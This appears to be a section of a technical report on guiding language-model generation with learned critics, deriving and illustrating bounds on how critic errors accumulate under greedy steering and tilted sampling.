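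Scherrer (2014), in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, arranges the coefficients in a hierarchy and shows that some can be finite where others are infinite. The mildest compares the training data only with the states that an optimal policy visits, and it gives much more useful numbers. For a pass-or-fail score, the base model restricted to passing answers is an optimal policy, because it always passes. It visits a prefix s exactly V(s)/V(x) times as often as the base model does, and this ratio is at most 1/V(x). On a prompt that the base model solves 1% of the time, the coefficient is therefore at most 100, whatever the length of the answer.

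Standard approximate policy iteration is a close relative of value iteration that evaluates a policy and then improves it. It has no guarantee in terms of this mild coefficient. The algorithms in Scherrer's comparison that do have one are more cautious. Conservative Policy Iteration mixes each new policy into the old one in small steps, which can take many more iterations. Another algorithm learns a separate policy for each step, working backward from the last, and has to store them all. Ordinary value iteration takes a maximum over every branch, so it can follow any branch the critic overrates. Good data about the best answers don't help if the critic scores another answer higher. Collecting new training text from the steered model can reveal some of these mistakes.

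### Why a maximum over noisy scores is too high

Taking the maximum of several noisy scores creates an upward bias, even when each score is unbiased. Munos and Szepesvári point out that the expected maximum is at least as high as the maximum of the expected scores, because the maximum tends to select scores with positive errors.

Suppose ten siblings all have a true value of 0.5, and the critic's scores for them have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.001. The highest score, about 0.5015 on average, becomes the training target for the parent. The next regression adds fresh noise, and the next backward step again takes the highest of ten scores. After 100 such steps, the score is too high by at least 0.15. If each step averaged the scores instead, the expected score would stay at 0.5.

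The bias nearly disappears when one sibling is better than the rest by much more than the noise, because the highest score then almost always belongs to the best one. The bias is largest among near-ties, where the choice of token hardly matters. But training carries the inflated value back to earlier forks, where it may be compared with the value of a branch that is actually better.

In the setting that Munos and Szepesvári study, the noise comes partly from sampling the next state. Keeping the bias small takes several samples per action, which for squared-error regression raises the number of samples needed for an error of ε from roughly 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε⁶. In text, the next prefix is known exactly, so this source of noise is absent. But the critic's fitting errors can have the same effect, and extra samples of the next state wouldn't reduce them.

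Critics are usually least reliable on continuations that are rare in their training data, so the inflation differs between siblings and cancels less than it would if the noise were equal everywhere. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) studied this problem in agents that learn from a fixed dataset. One agent learned to control a simulated running robot from an expert's recorded behaviour. Its critic predicted large positive returns, but the agent's actual returns were negative, and a larger dataset did not close the gap. The maximum kept selecting actions outside the data, where the critic's scores had never been trained against a correct target.

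Kumar and colleagues' remedy is to take the maximum only over actions to which the policy that generated the data gives more than some minimum probability. A tighter restriction keeps out more errors but may also exclude the best actions. A language-model critic could use the same restriction by taking the maximum only over tokens to which the base model assigns high probability. Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on control tasks, not on text. A limit on each token also still allows many unfamiliar combinations of tokens, as the 10^100 ratio above shows.

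### Learning from finished answers instead

Monte Carlo training avoids the chain of regressions by using the true final scores of rollouts as targets, where a rollout is a continuation that the base model generates to the end. An error at one prefix therefore can't pass back to an earlier one. If the regression is accurate to within δ, so is the value estimate, whether 10 or 1,000 tokens remain.

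Reaching a small δ is harder, though, because each target is noisy. If the base model succeeds from a prefix 1% of the time, one rollout gives a target of 0 or 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.1, ten times the true value of 0.01. Estimating that value to within 10% takes about 10,000 rollouts.

A network can pool evidence from similar prefixes, so a critic doesn't need 10,000 rollouts for each one. In *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*, Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014) criticise methods that use raw rollout averages for wasting data by estimating each sampled state separately. They also note that rollouts require a simulator, which many real problems lack. Text generation always has one, since the base model can continue any prefix. The FUDGE recipe uses less compute because it needs only one rollout for all the prefixes in it, but these shared targets can produce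 a critic that barely distinguishes siblings.

More rollouts reduce the noise, but the critic still estimates V_mean, which can favour the wrong opening, as in the tree with two openings. Kumar and colleagues show the same problem in a small grid world. The goal is in the bottom-left corner, but the policy that produced the data usually goes to the bottom right. When learning took the maximum over all actions, large errors spread from rarely visited squares into well-covered ones. Less error spread when learning only evaluated the data policy, but this gave the values of a policy that usually goes to the wrong corner. Restricting the maximum to actions with enough support in the data worked better than either method.

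Partial rollouts combine Monte Carlo training with bootstrapping. *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration* (Scherrer, Gabillon and colleagues, 2012) analyses targets that sum the rewards from following the policy for m steps and the critic's score for the state reached. For a text critic that estimates V_mean, this shortens the chain of regressions from H − h to about (H − h)/m. With 1,000 tokens left and m = 50, an error of δ can accumulate 20 times instead of 1,000.

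| Target for a prefix at step h | Value estimated | Largest value error if each fit is within δ | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final score of a complete rollout | V_mean | δ | Noisy targets |
| Critic's score after m rollout tokens | V_mean | About (H − h)δ/m | Some noise and some inherited error |
| Critic's average over next tokens | V_mean | (H − h)δ | Inherited error |
| Critic's highest score among next tokens | V_max | (H − h)δ | Inherited error and upward bias |

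The gain from longer rollouts is less certain when training also improves the policy. In the version of the algorithm that only fits a critic, the horizon factor in Scherrer and colleagues' loss bound is the same for every rollout length m. In another version, a separate classifier learns the policy from rollouts, and the critic's errors are multiplied by γ^m, which shrinks as m grows. With a fixed sampling budget, however, longer rollouts mean fewer starting points, so the classifier's estimation error grows roughly with √m. Without discounting, γ^m is 1, and longer rollouts remove the critic's influence only if they reach the end of the answer.

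### Which assumptions hold for language models

The assumption of a uniform error δ fails most clearly, because no training sample can include all 10^470 prefixes and a network's accuracy on the prefixes it has seen doesn't limit its error on the rest. The average-error bounds avoid this assumption, but they depend on a concentrability coefficient that is enormous when steering is unrestricted.

The bounds also assume something about the function class, the set of scoring functions that the critic can represent. Training can diverge even when this set contains the true value function, as in the simple counterexamples by Baird and by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that Munos and Szepesvári cite. This can happen with just two states. In one example, a critic with a single weight w scores the states w and 2w, both states lead to the second one, and every reward is zero. The true values are zero, which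 w = 0 represents perfectly. For any other w, both states get a target of 2γw, and the least-squares fit to these targets is a new weight of 1.2γw. At γ = 0.99 the weight grows by 19% per update, and after 100 updates it is about 30 million times its original size. The classical bound still holds, but it is useless here because the regression error grows with w and no fixed δ covers it.

The class must therefore be able to represent the targets that its own members produce. Munos and Szepesvári measure how far it falls short with the inherent Bellman error, the largest distance between any such target function and its best fit in the class. Nobody knows how to compute this for a large network. The regression analysis also assumes that training finds the best fit to the data, which gradient descent on a large network doesn't guarantee. Generation never returns to an earlier prefix, but the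 same weights score prefixes of every length, so an update at one length can still change the targets at another. Monte Carlo training is safer here because its targets stay fixed while the critic changes.

Xie and Jiang (2021), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, prove that a learner can succeed when the function class merely contains the true value function. Their algorithm compares candidate critics in pairs and keeps the one that passes every comparison. This is too slow for training a network but could help to choose among a few trained critics. The guarantee also requires stronger coverage than most of the bounds above. The data must include every action with reasonable probability, and no transition may lead to a state with a much higher probability than that state has in the data. Text generation has deterministic transitions, so it violates the second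 condition as badly as it violates Munos's. The amount of data required grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted loss, so halving ε takes 16 times as much data.

Xie and Jiang explain that a learner usually can't estimate the Bellman error from data, because one observed transition doesn't reveal the average over all possible next states. For a language model, developers can compute that average from the base model's token probabilities, so they can calculate a critic's Bellman error exactly at any prefix, including prefixes from steered text.

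## Always taking the token the critic rates highest

The critic's scores are fixed once training ends. Greedy steering is the simplest case for analysing how much errors in those scores worsen the finished answer. With an exact V_max, it finds the best answer in the tree, so the natural measure of loss is the gap between the best achievable score and the score it obtains.

### A loss of up to 2ε at every token

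Suppose that the critic's score for every prefix, including finished answers, is within ε of V_max, and that greedy steering compares all the siblings at each fork. At prefix s, let a be the best next token and b the one with the highest critic score. Then

V_max(s, b) ≥ V̂(s, b) − ε ≥ V̂(s, a) − ε ≥ V_max(s, a) − 2ε = V_max(s) − 2ε.

The first and third inequalities use the limit on the critic's error, and the second holds because b has the higher critic score. Taking b therefore lowers the best score still achievable by at most 2ε. After H choices nothing is left to write, V_max equals the final score, and the steered answer ŷ satisfies

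r(ŷ) ≥ V_max(x) − 2Hε.

If the critic scores finished answers exactly, the last choice loses nothing and H becomes H − 1.

The standard reference for this result covers discounted problems that never end. In the early 1990s, several learning programs worked well with approximate value functions, but it was unclear whether a small approximation error could cause arbitrarily bad behaviour. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, showed that it cannot, sharpening an earlier bound by Bertsekas. They consider the state where the greedy policy loses most, and call that loss L. The choice made there costs at most 2γε, and the next state can't lose more than L, so

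L ≤ 2γε + γL, which gives L ≤ 2γε/(1−γ).

For a critic that scores actions directly, as in Q-learning, the bound is 2ε/(1−γ). Mastin and Jaillet note that similar bounds exist for undiscounted problems with a finite horizon, the case that applies to text.

Discounting would also hide failures in text generation. Singh and Yee warn that when the only aim is to reach a goal, a small discount factor can make a policy that never gets there look almost as good as one that does. If γ is 0.99 and the only reward comes after 1,000 tokens, that reward has a weight of about 0.00004 at the prompt, so a policy that always fails would lose almost nothing in discounted value.

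For scores between 0 and 1 and an answer of 1,000 tokens, the undiscounted bound is 2,000ε. The loss can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.0005. Steering in blocks of 32 tokens cuts the number of choices to 32 and raises this threshold to about 0.016. But the block version compares only a few candidates sampled from the base model, and the bound doesn't include the loss from good blocks that weren't sampled.

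### A tree that reaches the bound

A better proof can't improve the bound without further assumptions. Consider answers made of two tokens, a and b, where every b lowers the final score by 2ε:

r(y) = 1 − 2ε · (number of b's in y).

The best answer contains only a's and scores 1. Now let the critic overrate every prefix that ends in b by ε and underrate every prefix that ends in a by ε. At any prefix s, the two options get the scores

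V̂(s, a) = V_max(s) − ε and V̂(s, b) = (V_max(s) − 2ε) + ε = V_max(s) − ε.

The two tokens' scores tie at every step. If ties go to b, greedy steering picks b every time and produces an answer that scores 1 − 2Hε. With 1,000 tokens and an ε of 0.0005, the answer scores 0 instead of 1, even though the critic's scores are never off by more than 0.0005.

The result doesn't depend on the tie-break. If each b lowers the value by 0.00099 instead of 0.001, the critic scores b strictly higher at every fork, and the answer still ends up with a value of only 0.01.

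### How badly the errors have to line up

Three conditions must hold at once in this tree. Nearly every token must affect the final score, the harm per token must be just small enough that the critic fails to detect it, and the critic's errors must favour the harmful token each time.

Random errors do much less damage than aligned ones. Suppose the tree is the same, but each sibling's error is drawn independently and uniformly between −ε and ε, and each choice of b loses c. Greedy steering then picks b with probability (2ε − c)²/(8ε²). This probability is zero when c is 2ε, so random errors cause no loss in the tree that was worst for aligned errors. The expected loss per token is largest when c is two-thirds of ε, where greedy steering picks b 22% of the time and loses 0.15ε on average. Over 1,000 tokens with an ε of 0.0005, the expected loss is 0.07, compared with 1 for aligned errors.

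Randomness makes mistakes rarer and reduces the loss from each one, but the expected loss still grows in proportion to H. V_max never rises along a path, because adding a token can only rule out possible endings. A lucky error at one fork therefore can't make up for what an unlucky error lost at another.

Learned critics probably fall between these cases. A network tends to repeat its misjudgements, so its errors add up in the same direction, but they do harm only if the text it overrates lowers the final score. Where every candidate token has the same V_max, picking any of them loses nothing, so if only 20 of the 1,000 tokens can affect the outcome, the bound falls from 2,000ε to 40ε.

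In the extreme case of pass-or-fail scores, V_max is always 1 or 0, so a single choice loses either the whole score or nothing. A critic with ε below 0.5 gives a score above 0.5 to every prefix that can still succeed and a score below 0.5 to every other prefix. Greedy steering therefore succeeds whenever success is possible, whatever H is, even though the general bound with an ε of 0.4 would allow a loss of 800.

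Such a critic is hard to get. In the earlier task with a single successful string of 100 digits, a critic that scored every prefix of up to 50 digits at zero was within 10^−15 of V_mean, but its error against V_max is 1 on every such prefix that leads to the right string. In natural text, V_max may instead be 1 almost everywhere, because a language model can usually write "let me start again" and recover from a bad opening, at least with some small probability. Even an exact critic would then give little guidance until very late in the answer. This is one reason to train critics on V_mean instead, for which greedy steering has a different guarantee.

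### Adding up the critic's scores along a path

A tighter analysis starts from the Bellman error. Greedy steering needs the version with a maximum in place of the average:

B_max(s) = V̂(s) − max_z V̂(s, z).

Suppose B_max lies between −δ and δ at every prefix and the critic scores finished answers correctly. One bound limits the value error in terms of the Bellman error, and another limits the lost score in terms of the value error. Combining them gives the loss of about H²δ mentioned earlier.

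Singh and Yee derive their Bellman error bound the same way. Substituting ε ≤ δ/(1−γ) into their theorem gives a bound that contains the square of the effective horizon. They cite Williams and Baird for tighter bounds of this type.

The square comes from counting the same error many times. A Bellman error at token 900 can affect the value error of all the prefixes before it, and the chained bound charges for it at each of those choices. Following the scores along a single path counts it once. At each step of greedy steering, the next prefix is the one with the highest score, so the critic's score drops by exactly B_max(s). The intermediate scores cancel when these drops are added up:

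V̂(x) − r(ŷ) = sum of B_max over the prefixes of ŷ.

Along the best answer y*, the next prefix might not have the highest score, so each drop is at least B_max(s):

V̂(x) − r(y*) ≥ sum of B_max over the prefixes of y*.

Subtracting the second line from the first removes V̂(x):

r(y*) − r(ŷ) ≤ (sum of B_max along ŷ) − (sum of B_max along y*) ≤ 2Hδ.

The backward pass makes this bound possible for a critic trained one level at a time. In the derivation, errors at prefixes shared by the path taken and the best path cancel. Errors after the paths split do harm only if the critic overrates prefixes on the path taken or underrates prefixes on the best path, relative to the critic's own scores one token later.

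A developer can easily observe the first sum by recording the critic's scores, because it equals the total drop in score from the prompt to the end of the answer. In the tree where each b is penalized, the score falls by 2ε after every b, from about 1 to about 0. The recorded scores don't reveal the second sum, because greedy steering never visits the best path after the split. If the critic gave that whole path a low score, the score on the chosen path could stay constant even though the answer was far from the best one.

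When each b makes the text worse, the loss comes from a thousand small mistakes, but it can also happen all at once. If the errors favour one style over another at every step, as in the earlier example of two styles, greedy steering can select an opening that is worse by nearly 2Hδ and may then make no further mistakes.

### When the horizon drops out

If B_max is zero everywhere, the critic is consistent in the sense that matters for greedy steering. It is the exact V_max for the final scores it assigns, r̂(y) = V̂(y), and greedy steering finds the answer with the highest r̂. If r̂ is within ε of the true score on every answer, then

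r(ŷ) ≥ r̂(ŷ) − ε ≥ r̂(y*) − ε ≥ r(y*) − 2ε.

The total loss is at most 2ε for an answer of any length, because the process is equivalent to a single choice between finished answers. If the critic has a small Bellman error δ as well as an error ε in its final scores, the total loss is at most 2ε + 2Hδ.

| What is known about the critic | Largest loss | Value for H = 1,000 and an error limit of 0.0001 |
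| --- | --- | --- |
| Every score is within ε of V_max | 2Hε | 0.2 |
| Bellman error is at most δ and final scores are exact, with bounds chained | About H²δ | 100 |
| Same critic, with scores added along each path | 2Hδ | 0.2 |
| Bellman error is zero and implied final scores are within ε | 2ε | 0.0002 |

Consistency doesn't make a critic more accurate, so the bound in the last row doesn't rule out accumulation. In the earlier tree where each b lowers the true score, a consistent critic that ties at every fork must give every finished answer the same score, although the true scores range from 1 − 2Hε to 1. The best single score is the midpoint, which is wrong by Hε at either end. With this error, the consistent-critic bound is 2Hε, the same loss as before.

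A consistent critic can therefore repeat a small mistake at every token only if its scores for some finished answers are badly wrong. This makes the mistake easier to find, because developers can often check finished answers directly, whereas nobody knows the true value of a prefix. But the guarantee holds only if r̂ is accurate on every answer in the tree. Greedy steering favors the answer with the highest r̂, so one badly overrated answer is enough to break the guarantee.

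### Critics built from model probabilities

Tilted sampling has a similar pair of bounds, with ratios in place of differences. Rohatgi and colleagues assume that the critic's score is within a factor κ of V_tilt at every prefix. They measure the result by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of answers. When the sampler can score every token, its distance from the target distribution π* is at most

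H · √(2 log κ) for a general critic, and √(2 log κ) for a consistent one.

Consistency here is defined using the base model's average over next tokens instead of the maximum. The proof resembles the one for greedy steering. A consistent critic is the exact value function for some other tilt, so tilted sampling reproduces that tilt's distribution. The remaining error is the difference between this distribution and the intended one over whole answers, and it doesn't depend on the number of tokens.

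To keep the distance below 0.1, a consistent critic needs a κ of about 1.005. For 1,000 tokens, the general bound requires ratios within about five parts in a billion, a precision we can't expect any trained network to reach.

Ordinary regression gives no reason for a critic to be consistent, but there is a way to guarantee it. Train a second language model π̃ to write good answers, and define the critic from the two models' probabilities:

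V̂(s, z) = V̂(s) · π̃(z | s) / π_ref(z | s).

Averaging the scores over z with the base model's probabilities cancels π_ref and leaves V̂(s) times the sum of π̃, which is 1. The scores are therefore consistent whatever π̃ has learned. Rohatgi and colleagues call this an implicit value function, while an explicit one is predicted directly by a network. Tilted sampling with the implicit function multiplies π_ref by π̃/π_ref, which gives π̃, so using this critic is equivalent to sampling from a retrained model.

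Rohatgi and colleagues cite experiments by Liu and co-authors in which implicit critics seemed to guide individual tokens better than explicit ones. They propose consistency as the explanation and add that implicit critics may be harder to learn. The explanation is plausible, but it compares critics with the same κ, which equal training effort may not produce. In the three-letter task, the critic that overrates prefixes ending in "a" by 10% has a κ of only 1.1. A consistent critic that favours "a" just as much at each choice would produce exactly the same text. Over 100 letters, its implied tilt for an answer of all a's would be about 13,800 times its tilt for all b's, when the true tilts are equal. Its κ would therefore have to be at least 117, and the consistent-critic bound would give no useful guarantee.

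The guarantee also depends on using the same base model throughout. If a developer takes the ratio from a pair of small models and uses it to steer a much larger one, the large model's probabilities don't cancel the ratio's denominator, so the scores are generally no longer consistent. Greedy steering also works poorly with implicit critics, because it ranks tokens only by the ratio. A token whose probability rises from one in a million to one in 100,000 gets a ratio of 10 and can outrank every sensible token. Tilted sampling would still almost never pick it, because it multiplies the ratio by π_ref.

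### Doing no worse than the base model

Most of the critics described so far estimate V_mean, and a good estimate of V_mean can be far from V_max, so the bounds on the loss relative to the best answer don't apply to them. A more modest guarantee does apply, which compares steered text with what the base model would have written without steering.

The guarantee rests on the performance difference lemma, which appears in Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Define the advantage of a token as the amount by which it changes the base model's expected score:

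A(s, z) = V_mean(s, z) − V_mean(s).

If any other policy σ writes an answer, the changes in V_mean along it add up to r(y) − V_mean(x), because all the intermediate values cancel. Averaging over answers from σ gives

E_σ[ r(y) ] − V_mean(x) = E_σ[ sum of A(s, z) over the tokens of y ].

In the discounted form that Kakade and Langford prove, the right-hand side is the average advantage over the states that σ visits, divided by 1 − γ. The lemma is useful because it averages the base model's advantages over text from σ. To tell whether a new policy is better, it is enough to know how its choices would change the old policy's expected return at the prefixes the new policy reaches.

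For greedy steering with an exact V_mean, every advantage is at least zero, because the highest value among the siblings can't be below their average. Steering therefore never does worse than the base model on average. If the critic is within ε of V_mean everywhere, each choice falls short of the best sibling by at most 2ε, so

r(ŷ) ≥ V_mean(x) − 2Hε.

Kakade and Langford give the discounted counterpart, which they credit to Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis. It bounds the loss relative to the old policy by 2γε/(1−γ). The error term is the same as in Singh and Yee's bound, but the old policy is an easier standard to meet. In the earlier tree with two openings, a base model that chooses Left or Right equally often scores 0.075 on average. Greedy steering with an exact V_mean chooses Left and scores 0.1, which satisfies the guarantee although the best answer scores 1.

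The 2Hε term also leaves out the gains from steering. Let G(s) be the advantage of the best token at s. The chosen token's advantage is at least G(s) − 2ε, so steering beats the base model whenever G averages more than 2ε along the steered path. For a prompt that the base model solves 30% of the time, the advantages along any successful answer add up to 0.7. Over 1,000 tokens, they average 0.0007 per token, and if the gains are spread evenly, even an ε of 0.0005 is too large for the guarantee to show an improvement. If the gains instead come from ten positions worth 0.07 each, steering with an ε of 0.01 still gains at least 0.05 at each of them. It could lose those gains at the other 990 positions, but only where the candidate tokens differ in value.

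If the critic is consistent, the error bound in this comparison also doesn't depend on the answer's length. Consistency means that V̂(s) equals the average of the critic's scores after the next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. At least one next token therefore scores V̂(s) or higher, so the critic's score never falls during greedy steering. If the implied final scores are within ε of the truth, the answer's true score is at least V_mean(x) − 2ε.

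All of these guarantees limit the error at every prefix. Conservative Policy Iteration, the cautious method that Kakade and Langford introduced, can work with a small average error instead. In text, it would mean taking the critic's top token with a small probability α at each step and sampling from the base model otherwise. Most of the critic's choices then follow text that the base model wrote, so their effect depends mainly on the average advantage over that text, which is where the training data come from. Let A be the sum over positions of this average advantage, and let M be the largest amount, up or down, by which the critic's choice changes V_mean at any prefix. For a fixed horizon, Kakade and Langford's argument gives an improvement of at least

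αA − α²MH².

The second term accounts for cases where an earlier choice by the critic has already led to unfamiliar text. With 1,000 tokens, an A of 0.5 and an M of 0.01, the best α is one token in 40,000, and the guaranteed gain is about 0.000006. A useful improvement would take a great many rounds, and the advantages would have to be re-estimated for the new mixture each time. Scherrer (2018), in *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, calls the prescribed step very conservative and reports that a fixed α such as 0.1 works well in practice. With an α of 0.1, the second term in the example is 100, so the formula no longer guarantees any improvement.

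## Sampling tokens in proportion to the critic's score

Greedy steering produces one answer per prompt, so that answer's score measures the effect of the critic's errors. Tilted sampling produces a different answer each time and is meant to reproduce the whole target distribution π*. It does so with the exact V_tilt, but with a learned critic it samples from a different distribution, σ. The natural measure of the effect of the critic's errors is then the distance between σ and π*.

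### Measuring the distance

One measure is the total variation distance (TV) from the previous section. With S ranging over all sets of answers, it is

TV(σ, π*) = max over S of |σ(S) − π*(S)| = ½ Σ_y |σ(y) − π*(y)|.

The total variation distance between two distributions over answers runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common. If the distance is 0.2, the frequency of any property of an answer, such as being correct or having a certain length, differs by at most 20 percentage points between the two distributions. If answers are scored between 0 and 1, the average score differs by at most 0.2.

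The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(σ ‖ π*) = E_σ[ log( σ(y) / π*(y) ) ].

KL(σ ‖ π*) has no upper limit, and it is infinite if σ can produce an answer that has zero probability under π*. When the tilt is exp(r/β), π* maximizes an objective that trades off score against drift. The regret of σ, meaning its shortfall from the best achievable value of that objective, is exactly β · KL(σ ‖ π*). By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most √(KL/2).

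KL suits token-by-token generation because it adds up exactly. The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. This gives the chain rule:

KL(σ ‖ π*) = Σ_h E_σ[ KL( σ(· | s_{h−1}) ‖ π*(· | s_{h−1}) ) ].

Each term measures the bias at one fork, averaged over the prefixes that the steered model generates. No term is negative, so a bias at one fork can't cancel the KL from another. But small biases contribute little. If a token should have probability ½ and the critic raises it to ½ + Δ, the KL at that fork is about 2Δ², so halving the bias cuts its contribution to a quarter.

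### A critic that slightly favours one letter

The three-letter task that forbids c shows how these contributions build up. Its target π* is uniform over all strings of a's and b's. The critic is the one from Rohatgi and colleagues that is exact except for overrating prefixes that end in a, here by a factor of 1 + ε. Tilted sampling with this critic picks each letter with probability

σ(a) = (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), σ(b) = 1/(2 + ε), σ(c) = 0.

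At ε = 0.1, the probability of a rises from 0.50 to about 0.524. The odds are the same at every position, whatever tokens came before.

All strings with the same number of a's are equally likely under σ, and also under π*. The distance between the two distributions over answers is therefore the distance between two distributions over the number of a's. For long answers, both counts are close to normal, with a standard deviation of about √H/2. Their means lie d = ε√H/(2 + ε) standard deviations apart, which gives

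TV ≈ 2Φ(d/2) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ε = 0.1:

| Letters (H) | Extra a's on average | Standard deviation of the count | KL | TV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.4 | 5 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 16 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 238 | 50 | 11 | 0.98 |

At 1,000 letters, for example, about 23% of target answers and 78% of steered ones have 512 or more a's. At 10,000 letters, one can almost always tell from the count alone which distribution an answer came from. Yet no steered answer of any length contains a c, so every one gets the full score, just as under the target.

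The number of extra a's grows in proportion to H, but the ordinary variation in the count grows with √H and hides part of the excess. TV therefore grows roughly with ε√H until it nears 1. Each a makes an answer 4.8% too likely, and each b makes it 4.8% too unlikely. Most of these errors cancel because a typical target answer has nearly as many a's as b's, but the remaining error is still large over a long enough answer. At 10,000 letters, every answer with at most 5,000 a's is at least 85,000 times less likely than it should be, and these answers make up about half of the target distribution.

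Rohatgi and colleagues also trained critics on this task using 500 to 10,000 sampled answers, for answer lengths of 5 to 10 letters. They used the true score for finished answers, so every output was valid. Tilted sampling still had a higher KL from the target than a sampler that can delete tokens, and the difference was largest for the longer answers. Nothing about the task makes the true values hard to learn, so ordinary training errors were enough to produce the effect.

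The √H pattern isn't special to this critic. Suppose every score is within a factor κ of V_tilt, in either direction. The KL at each fork is then at most (log κ)²/2, by a standard result called Hoeffding's lemma. The chain rule and Pinsker's inequality turn this into

TV ≤ ½ · log κ · √H.

Scores within about 0.6% of the truth are enough to keep TV below 0.1 over 1,000 tokens. The general bound from Rohatgi and colleagues in the previous section is far stricter because it uses a loose limit on the distance at each fork and then adds up the distances, so it doesn't account for the squaring of small biases or the cancellation. An accuracy of 0.6% at every prefix is still hard for a trained network to achieve, but it is no longer unrealistic.

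### A critic that is one token late

In the letter task the critic is a little wrong at every fork. Rohatgi and colleagues' other example uses scores that would be exactly right if they arrived one token sooner. The base model writes H random bits, the final score is the fraction of 1s, and β is 1/H. Under the target distribution, each bit is 1 with probability e/(1 + e), about 73%. The exact value of a prefix is

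V_tilt(s_h) = ((1 + e)/2)^(H−h) · exp(number of 1s in s_h),

so a 1 gets e times the value of its sibling 0. The late critic gives each prefix the exact value of the prefix one bit shorter:

V̂(s_h) = V_tilt(s_{h−1}).

Siblings get the same score because they have the same parent, so tilted sampling reproduces the base model. One token later, the score does depend on whether the previous bit was a 1, but that factor is common to both new siblings and cancels. A sampler that only moves forward can't use this information, although one that can delete the last token could.

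The critic's scores are never wrong by more than a factor of 1.86, but steering has no effect, so the average score is 0.50 instead of 0.73. The regret is log((1 + e)/2) − ½, or about 0.12, for answers of any length. It is smaller than the 0.23 lost in score because staying with the base model reduces the drift penalty by 0.11. The KL divergence is the regret divided by β, so it grows in proportion to H. At 100 bits, it is 12 and the TV is about 0.98.

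A real critic could easily be late, because a finished sentence or reasoning step is often easier to judge than an unfinished one. Rohatgi and colleagues built a task with this property. The base model writes blocks of bits in which all but the last bit are random, and the last bit is 1 if the number of 1s before it is odd and 0 otherwise. An answer succeeds if every block ends in 0. The last random bit determines whether its block will end in 0, but to score that bit the critic must compute the parity of all the block's random bits, which networks learn slowly. One position later, the critic only has to check whether the bit is 0.

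In training, the networks became accurate at the block endings well before they became accurate one position earlier. During that interval, tilted sampling picks the deciding bit of each block at random. With eight blocks it succeeds about once in 256 attempts, and each additional block halves the chance. The task is artificial, and its difficulty comes from parity, which has no close counterpart in ordinary prose. Still, the result shows that a late critic can arise from standard training, without anyone shifting its scores by hand.

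### When the error grows in proportion to length

Zhu and Lu limit the Bellman error instead of the value error. With a Bellman ratio of at most 1 + ε at every prefix, they prove that after t tokens

TV(σ_t, π̂_t) ≤ 2tε.

Here σ_t is the distribution of steered prefixes of length t, and π̂_t is the distribution proportional to π_ref · V̂ over the same prefixes. If the critic scores finished answers correctly, π̂_H is the target distribution π*.

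The proof follows the two distributions one token at a time. If a prefix is drawn from π̂_t and tilted sampling adds a token, the result is almost a draw from π̂_{t+1}. The only difference is that a prefix's weight in π̂_t depends on its own score, whereas in π̂_{t+1} it depends on the average score of its continuations. The Bellman condition keeps these two weights within a factor of 1 + ε of each other, so the result is within 2ε of π̂_{t+1} in TV. Applying the same random rule to two distributions never moves them further apart, so the distance from earlier tokens can't grow, and each new token adds at most 2ε.

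To guarantee a distance of at most δ over an answer of H tokens, ε must be at most δ/(2H). For 1,000 tokens and a distance of 0.1, the score of every prefix must match the average score one token later to within 0.005%. The same 1/H scaling appears in Zhu and Lu's lower bound for all samplers.

Zhu and Lu conclude that tilted sampling can't reach the desired accuracy when ε is above δ/(2H). The theorem doesn't support that, because an upper bound shows only which errors are small enough to be safe. The earlier critic, whose scores drift by a factor of 1 + ε for each remaining token, can exceed this limit without causing any sampling error. The bound is also far too high for the critic that favours the letter a. That critic's Bellman error is 0.05 when ε is 0.1, because the average over the next letters already includes half of the inflation. The bound therefore reaches 1 after 10 letters,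 when the actual distance is about 0.06.

Still, no better bound can avoid linear growth for every critic with a small Bellman error. A simplified version of a tree that Zhu and Lu use in their lower bound shows why. The base model opens with Left or Right equally often, and the critic gives both openings a score of 1. After Left, each further token multiplies the score by 1 + ε. After Right, each one divides it by the same factor. The final scores are correct, so Left deserves odds of (1 + ε)^(2(H−1)) to 1, but tilted sampling gives it even odds. With ε = 0.0005:

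| Tokens (H) | Target probability of Left | Probability under tilted sampling | TV | Bound 2Hε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 500 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 1 |

Doubling the length doubles the distance, at about a quarter of the rate that the bound allows.

All of the distance here comes from the first fork. After that, siblings have equal scores and equal true values, so every later choice is sampled correctly. The local errors along a branch all have the same sign, so they add up to a large value error at the opening that no single one reveals, and tilted sampling then makes that first draw with the wrong odds. In the letter task, by contrast, the value error never exceeds 10%, and the distance comes from thousands of small biases that partly cancel. The distance grows at most with √H if the critic's value error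 is limited at every prefix, but can grow with H if only the disagreement between one step and the next is limited.

*ETS* (2026), which guides generation with scores estimated from samples instead of a trained critic, has a similar bound on its distance from the target. The bound grows linearly with the number of guidance steps and shrinks as the method draws more candidates or estimates their scores more accurately. *ETS* warns that this doesn't make it most accurate to use a single step, which means writing several complete answers and choosing among them. Errors can't accumulate over a single step, but good complete answers can be too rare to find, as in the 100-letter task.

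### Valid answers in the wrong proportions

A large distance from π* lowers the score only if the critic's errors line up with it. When σ writes only answers that π* can also write, the exact relation is

E_σ[r] − E_π*[r] = Cov_π*( σ(y)/π*(y), r(y) ).

The score falls if the answers that σ makes too likely tend to score below average. In the letter task every valid answer has the same score, so the covariance is zero even when TV is 0.98. The late critic makes answers with few 1s too likely, and those answers score low.

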